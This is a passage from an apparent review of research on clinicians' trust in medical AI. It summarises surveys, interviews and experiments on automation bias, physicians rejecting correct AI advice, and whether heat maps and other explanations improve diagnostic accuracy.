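Researchers can vary the description of a system and see how clinicians' ratings change, rather than asking clinicians what matters to them. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three imagined systems. They rated a triage system as less explainable (3.92) than the other two (4.47 and 4.54), but the systems' trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. With about 23 clinicians per system, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

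When asked directly, clinicians tend to put accuracy first. Health professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* treated accurate and reliable output as the main precondition for trust, and said that errors or confused information sharply reduced it. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and freedom from bias ranked above explainability as reasons for trust, although participants still consistently asked for explanations.

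### What doctors want from regulators and hospitals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% used AI for at least one task at work. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

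When physicians were asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Fewer than half gave the same importance to whether other physicians they knew were using the tool, though colleagues may influence doctors more than doctors realise or admit.

The physicians also ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on legal liability came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of the physicians ranked them highest. Monitoring of products after release (3.4) and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA (3.6) came next. Requirements to tell patients about the use of AI came last (4.8). None of the seven measures would have required a system to explain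 its output, so the ranking does not measure how much the physicians would have valued such a rule. In their own practices, 55% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it.

Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, did offer opacity as an answer. They surveyed 335 people, about two-thirds of them senior physicians, in early 2025. Respondents could tick as many concerns about language models as they liked:

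| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Errors in decisions | 75.5% |
| Bias | 73.1% |
| Data security and privacy | 55.8% |
| Over-reliance on technology | 51.3% |
| Lack of transparency in decisions | 45.7% |

Two-thirds of respondents had no confidence in the existing oversight of language models. Asked who should regulate the models, 65% chose professional medical associations, 60% hospitals and other health care organisations, 52% government agencies and 29% technology companies. Of the 153 respondents worried about transparency, 83% favoured regular audits, but audits were nearly as popular among those with other worries.

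These percentages may not hold for clinicians in general. Rao and colleagues sent the survey to 22,918 people on the mailing list of a hospital innovation centre, and 1.46% completed it. People who join such a list and answer its surveys are probably more interested in AI than most doctors are.

### Why opacity troubles clinicians

Interviews involve far fewer people than surveys, but they let clinicians give their reasons. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 health professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. Most of them were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools.

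Several of the clinicians firmly believed they were responsible for errors. If a patient receives a wrong interpretation of a scan, one said, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Most still did not insist on knowing how the software works, at least for images, because they could look at the same scan and decide for themselves. One participant, who compared the tool's result with their own assessment, said, "I don't need to know how it is done inside". Some participants did want to know how a model had reached its decision, for example to find out whether they had missed something in their own examination. For tools that predict patient outcomes, they wanted this information to help plan treatment.

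These clinicians accepted responsibility because they could check the result. Otherwise, they would be answerable for a judgement they could not assess. The AMA's physicians, who put liability rules first, may have had that situation in mind. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertain results.

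Clinicians may also have to justify a decision to the patient. In Khumalo and Alaqra's interviews, one participant thought that transparent tools would help clinicians explain their conclusions to patients, reassure the clinicians and give them a chance to learn. Philosophers emphasize the duty to justify decisions to patients, but clinicians have said little about it. The Stanford physicians of 1980 had a related worry, and on balance expected patients to blame the computer for errors in treatment.

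Disagreement with the system is harder to deal with. A doctor can ask a colleague who disagrees what they noticed, but some of the cancer specialists complained that they could not tell what an opaque system's output was based on. Looking at the scan again will not always help, because AI sometimes detects a cancer that several clinicians cannot see. Clinicians who overrule the system may send home a patient who has cancer, while those who defer to it may order a biopsy for a false alarm that none of them can explain.

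In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud as they considered an AI system's treatment recommendations, some of which came with explanations. One clinician was surprised that a recommendation was based on a change in blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure related to kidney function. The study suggests that explanations may have led clinicians to consider more factors, especially when a recommendation went against their own judgement.

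People discussing medical AI online raise the same difficulty unprompted. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said that people can know what laboratory tests and scans are based on, unlike AI. In other posts, users worried that clinicians would struggle to validate or challenge AI recommendations. Anyone can post on Reddit, so these are not necessarily clinicians' views.

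### Guidance on use

In the Dutch interviews, the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians were more interested in how to use an output, what to do next and how the system fitted into their existing work. Some tried systems themselves to learn how they behaved. A radiologist might learn more from knowing that a fracture detector often misses cracks in the wrist than from a description of its layers, and that kind of guidance can be given without explaining how the detector works internally.

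Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people who screen patients at a Danish online clinic. These psychologists tried a small neural network that suggests whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The network first combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score, much as a psychologist would, then uses those scores and some personal details to calculate a probability for each treatment. It repeats the calculation 100 times, switching off a random 5% of its values each time. The screen shows how widely the results vary, along with the scores that count for and against the suggestion.

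The psychologists found the familiar scores and the evidence on both sides helpful, and they liked seeing the model's uncertainty. They would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance. Because the patients were invented, the psychologists could only say what they expected to do, and they may act differently when they have ten minutes to decide about a real patient.

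### Questions that invite a wish for explanations

Kelly and colleagues' interview guide included questions about how important it was to see exactly how the AI weighed the questionnaire scores, and whether data on the system's past accuracy would help the psychologist's trust. Few people would say no to either, because both questions offer something useful without mentioning a drawback. In a clinic, an explanation takes time to read, and a readable model may be less accurate.

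Some surveys ask more openly leading questions. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) asked 30 medical students how far they agreed with the statement "I trust AI more with explanations". *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists similar wording from other studies, including a question about whether the explanation increased the respondent's trust. A neutral survey would ask about trust without mentioning explanations, and compare answers from people who had and had not seen one.

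Trust also means different things in different studies. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, found that only 35% of the studies it covered defined the word, and no two used the same definition. One respondent may rate the software's accuracy while another rates the company that sells it, so pooling their answers would be misleading.

Even when a question is neutral, the accuracy of the answer depends on how well clinicians know their own behavior. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants was sure they never trusted an AI tool blindly. Another had seen reviewers accept whatever the AI marked instead of trusting their own assessment. The participants who described this habit had noticed it in their colleagues.

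## Experiments on following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Experiments can directly measure how often clinicians accept AI advice blindly, whereas interviews are a poor guide to this. Researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, add advice that is wrong for some cases, and record what the clinicians decide. The clinicians do not know in advance which advice is wrong.

To separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of the help that right advice would have given, researchers need some answers given without advice. Suppose radiologists read 80% of scans correctly with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. If they would have read 50% correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 10 points and the right advice raised it by 30. If they would have read 75% correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered it by 35 points and the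 right advice raised it by 5.

Researchers can get unaided answers from a separate group or from the same clinicians who receive the advice. For example, in *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians for decisions on written cases of urinary tract infection before and after showing them a diagnostic signal. Researchers can also use before-and-after answers to calculate the acceptance and resistance rates. Some of the best-known experiments collected no unaided answers.

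### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast finding is. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

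| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a finding look more serious than it was.

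Every reading came with a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. Most of it is probably harm, since radiologists are unlikely to get only one mammogram in five right on their own. But the scoring was strict. Choosing category 4 instead of 5 counted as an error, although both normally lead to a biopsy.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied how a commercial AI tool's real mistakes affected readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. This is better evidence of harm because it compares the same readers on the same cancers.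 Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently when using the tool, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. On healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and the tool displayed marks scoring as low as 10, so low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool and only two did with it.

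In another experiment, false alarms did mislead readers, but mainly inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, these results are weak evidence of how much experience a radiologist needs.

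### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Physicians can often ignore a chatbot's advice altogether, unlike a mark on a scan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether physicians would still follow wrong advice when using it was optional. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In mid-2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

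Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a scale that covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps. Those offered partly wrong recommendations averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss must have been even larger among those who did.

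The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the second group not getting help on three cases, rather than from its members giving up correct ideas. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it, but it does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make wrong advice harmless. Experience may protect physicians better than training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on written reasons in which experienced physicians remained as accurate when given wrong advice, while medical students deferred to it more.

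### Patients whose recovery contradicted the software

Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants got feedback on whether an AI system was right, which a physician reading a mammogram does not get that day. The 223 participants, who said they were physicians, gave a drug to a series of fictitious patients. The system had labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. Participants could have discovered this from the patients' outcomes.

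In the first experiment, the drug was moderately effective for everyone. Digital Health Insights reports that participants judged it highly effective in patients labelled highly sensitive and moderately effective in the rest. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and participants made the same kind of mistake.

These results are worrying for hospitals that rely on staff to notice when a system goes wrong, because the participants had the evidence in front of them. But they knew nothing about the invented drug except what they learned from the software and the outcomes. A doctor who has prescribed a real drug for years has other reasons to doubt a label. The participants also self-reported their profession.

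### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Rejecting right advice is harder to notice than following wrong advice, because the doctor does no better than before. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied such rejections with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, a neural network's probability for each finding, or both. The researchers planted no errors and took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

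The network's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the radiologist's reading and the network's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the network's output moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas the clinical history did.

The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the network was confident that a finding was absent. They got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, and also when they had been confident on their own that nothing was there. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

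log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds are those she gave without the AI. The AI evidence is how many times more common the network's output is among patients with the finding than among those without it. A radiologist who used both correctly would have b and d equal to 1, but the estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding. The network then gives an output that is ten times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. If this were entirely new evidence, she should raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 35%.

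Agarwal and colleagues attribute the readings that got worse to radiologists treating the network's output as independent of their own reading, when both come from the same X-ray. Giving the network too little weight cannot explain these losses, since a radiologist who moves too short a distance in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. For example, a radiologist may already suspect a finding because of a faint shadow when the network gives it a probability of 30%. That is higher than for most patients, so she takes it as support. But the 30% already takes the shadow into account, so it may be a reason to lower her estimate. When the network's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct use would have lowered them.

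Distrust does not seem to be the main cause. At the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a separate experiment and in a new analysis of the radiologists' data. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate, so trust has some influence.

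Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. The hospital would need to be sure that the AI was as reliable on its own patients as in the experiment, since no one would check the cases the AI handled alone.

### Physicians with GPT-4

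The best-known example of a good model giving its users little help is a trial from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

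The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

Some physicians may have seen excellent answers from GPT-4 and rejected them, but Goh and colleagues did not collect a first answer from each physician before GPT-4 replied, so readers cannot tell from the scores how often this happened. The physicians also wrote their own questions without training, whereas the researchers had refined theirs in advance. A physician who asked only about one odd laboratory result would not have seen the answer that scored 92%. A hospital would need a different remedy for physicians who don't get good advice than for those who reject it.

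### Why rejecting right advice costs more as systems improve

GPT-4 is now an old model. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that some researchers argue language models already surpass physicians in at least five areas, including diagnosis and treatment recommendations. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared Microsoft's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which each had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

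In 100 of the hard cases, the system alone is right in 47 more, on average, than the physician alone. This is the difference between the two figures, and it stays the same however the mistakes overlap. If the mistakes are unrelated, the system alone is right in about 53 cases and the physician alone in about 6.

A physician who accepts 40% of right advice and resists 90% of wrong advice, the rates of the cautious clinician in the earlier invented example, would make about 57 correct diagnoses out of 100. Following the system every time would give her 83. She would lose about 32 correct diagnoses by rejecting right advice and less than one by accepting wrong advice. With a weak system, such as the one in that example that was right only 60% of the time, a physician would lose more than she gained by always following it.

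The Microsoft comparison does not show that physicians should defer to such a system in a clinic. The patients were simulated, the cases were much harder than those in ordinary practice, and a system can lose accuracy when its cases differ from its training data. The physicians also worked without the system, so the study did not measure how they would have used its advice. But rejecting right advice may be a greater danger than following wrong advice, and a hospital that trains staff only to be suspicious of AI protects only against following wrong advice.

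### Remedies that do not explain the system

After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch proposed showing radiologists how confident the system is in each suggestion, RSNA reported. Researchers have since tested several similar measures that either tell clinicians when to rely on a system or change how they consult it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up of the ChatGPT trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician could consult the model's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw two warning cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of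 three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial presented the cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light is more promising than the general accuracy figure, which is the same for right and wrong recommendations. But the traffic light depends on other models to detect errors, and they may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one that arises because all the models learned from similar texts.

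Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases as Goh and colleagues but changed how clinicians consulted the model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 70 clinicians pasted in the whole case, so a badly chosen question could not make the advice worse. The model produced its own analysis and could then compare it with the clinician's, noting agreements and disagreements and criticising each diagnosis. Clinicians who consulted the model first averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then revised averaged 82%, compared with a baseline of 75%. The model alone averaged 87%.

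This gain is much larger than the one in the earlier trial, which suggests that many of Goh's physicians did not get the best advice the model could give. But a second look at the case may account for part of the improvement, because the 75% came from the first answers of the clinicians who later revised, and no group revised its answers without the model. The participants were also more used to generative AI, which 39% used at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial. And the model's written criticisms are a kind of explanation, so the gain may not come from the workflow alone.

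One group in Everett and colleagues' trial answered twice. Between the two answers, its scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the group's cases). Asking the clinician to answer first also caused a problem, because the model tended to repeat the clinician's answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model had. A physician who takes that agreement as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as Agarwal's radiologists.

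Another option is to show how the system performed on similar past cases. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 people. Showing its performance on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, which suggests that people can learn when to rely on an opaque system without understanding how it works. The paper's abstract does not mention whether any participants were clinicians, and doctors may already have a sense of which cases are difficult.

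### How the experiments differ from clinical work

The systems in these experiments gave wrong advice too often for any hospital to knowingly buy them. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, 47% of the cases in Chen's and half of the cases with altered recommendations in Qazi's trials. Researchers choose high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of readings to observe enough mistakes. Based on the accuracy rates in Dratsch's table, an inexperienced radiologist would be right about 62% of the time if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 77% of the time if 5% were.

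How often clinicians follow wrong advice might also depend on how often they see it. Doctors will probably become wary after catching three errors in an hour, and may stop looking for errors if they have not seen one for a month. The experiments could therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice but understate how often clinicians follow it when it is rare.

A high error rate also makes any remedy that increases clinicians' scepticism look better than it is. Suppose the clinician in the earlier example, who gets 800 of 1,000 cases right on her own, sees a warning that raises her resistance to wrong advice by 20 points but lowers her acceptance of right advice by the same amount.

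| | Half of the advice wrong | 5% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers saved by resisting wrong advice | 80 | 8 |
| Correct answers lost by rejecting right advice | 20 | 38 |
| Net effect of the warning | +60 | −30 |

The same warning would appear to work in the experiment but do harm in the hospital. Qazi's traffic light should do better because it varies by case, but an overall score does not show whether it also discouraged physicians from following some good recommendations.

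Using a system's real errors, as Chen's team did, makes the advice more realistic, but the cases the software gets wrong may also be hard for people, as *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) notes. In that paper's experiment, clinicians were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but about as accurate as clinicians with no AI.

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already questioned the patient and selected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic test, in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still talking to a simulated patient. This test, too, found a sign that physicians relied too much on the AI.

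A mistake in an experiment also harms nobody and cannot lead to a lawsuit, so participants may check less carefully than they would for a patient, or feel freer to overrule the software. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same films for real patients, which is some evidence that they made a proper effort. It does not show that they would treat the AI's advice the same way at work.

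Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI's effects on physicians' diagnoses in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judged that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or a few sessions, and reliance changes over longer periods. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year.

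## Experiments that add heat maps and other image explanations

In most of those experiments, clinicians saw a suggestion or a probability without a reason for it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give the same advice with and without one. If they compare explained advice with no advice, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain tumour study by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The heat map contributed only 0.8 of a point to the six-point gain, and that 0.8-point difference could be due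 to chance. When the explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Researchers also need to report cases of right and wrong advice separately, because gains in one can hide losses in the other.

### Heat maps for a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 American states. Each received short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on the two cases presented without AI.

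Six more cases came with a model's rating for each disease. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three cases and from models deliberately trained to be biased in the other three. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

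| Change from unaided accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI. The heat maps also added only a small gain with the accurate model, so they seem to have had little effect in either direction.

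Jabbour's test was favourable to heat maps because the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In Chapagai's tests of X-ray networks, false alarms nearly always came with colour on the chest, so doctors had no visible sign of the error. But because a heat map only marks a location, clinicians in Jabbour's test still had to see that the colour lay over bone, recall that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. They could have spotted a written rule about age far more easily.

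More accurate maps might not have solved the problem. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023; also described by Ud Din and colleagues) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the results did not depend on how accurately a heat-map method represented a network. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, either alone or with numerical descriptions of the finding.

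Clinicians may not examine explanations more closely when they most need to. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Four ways of presenting a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared showing an AI prediction alone with adding one of three kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In the main experiment, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. All of them saw the system's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw either a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts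 images. The system was right about 79% of the time.

The task was so hard that the physicians, working on their own, put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that AI predictions without explanations raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and predictions with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The gains with heat maps and similar images fell between these two figures.

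Clinicians performed 8.1 points worse on average with written reasons than with plain predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant (the preprint gives a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Clinicians did perform best on average with a prediction alone, as Zewe says in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the explanations may have made no difference.

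Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four groups. Orson Xu, who led the study, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. But these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. About half of them answered before they saw the advice, and the system was wrong in two or three of each physician's 12 cases, so this half received wrong advice in roughly 190 cases. At their usual accuracy, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of those cases, or five or six for each kind of explanation, which is far too few to measure how often physicians resist wrong advice.

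The physicians probably lost much more by giving right advice too little weight. With the system's help, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases on average. Even if the system was also right in all of these cases, the physicians put its diagnosis first in only about 42% of the cases it got right. They were more willing to list it second or third, since the right diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases.

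Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the system more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the photographs were equally hard for both groups. The study's measure of deference is weaker. It classes people as deferential if they were wrong in every case where the system was wrong. A physician who ignored the system but could not identify those two or three rashes would count as deferential. At 11.5% accuracy, roughly seven or eight in ten physicians would fall into that category by chance. The study also found that the most deferential participants were the least accurate unaided, which is unsurprising given this measure.

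In a second experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time unaided, so wrong advice could do them more harm. The system was right on ten of each person's 12 images.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change when the system was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
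| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the system was right also hurt more when it was wrong, which is what one would expect if they persuaded people without making the advice easier to check. Written reasons had the best overall result because the system was usually right. On these figures, they would do worse than a plain prediction if the system were right less than about 58% of the time. The heat map changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction compared with a plain prediction, so it did little to persuade people.

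### Pointing to a place or to a similar case

Heat maps may be a poor test of explanations in general, because they leave so much for the clinician to interpret. Prinster and colleagues (2024) instead used chest X-rays to compare local explanations, which pointed to features of the patient's own image, with global explanations, which used prototypes (typical examples of a diagnosis). Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, report that radiologists who received local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice.

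A feature on the patient's own film is easier to check than a comparison with another patient's film, which may explain the gain in accuracy. Being more receptive to advice helps only when the advice is right. Comparing two explanations also cannot show whether either is better than advice without an explanation. The radiologists in Prinster's study were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them, so a survey of which type they relied on would probably have missed the effect.

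*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared plain diagnostic advice with advice that also marked where the condition was visible on the X-ray. Physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis that experts had verified. The marks helped physicians who were not experts at reading X-rays, but those who were experts did not improve significantly. Because all of the advice was correct, the experiment could not show whether the marks helped physicians see the disease or merely encouraged them to agree.

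Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network, which compares each image with past images as part of its calculation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and then with its heat maps and matching images as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The second improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came last.

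The explanations affected individuals very differently. Six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and that person's error grew by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and so stopped looking at its estimates. A third followed the network on every image, with or without explanations, and commented that proven accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to London's position.

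Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved, but with only ten people, this is weak evidence that clinicians can judge whether an explanation helps them. In Nagendran's experiment, however, doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not match how much it influenced their prescribing.

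The task may explain some of the confusion, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and are not trained to do it by eye. When the network matched part of one skull to part of another, they had little knowledge to judge the match by. The network's average error was only 9.4 days, so on average they would have done better to copy its estimate than to think about its explanations.

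### Named signs of melanoma

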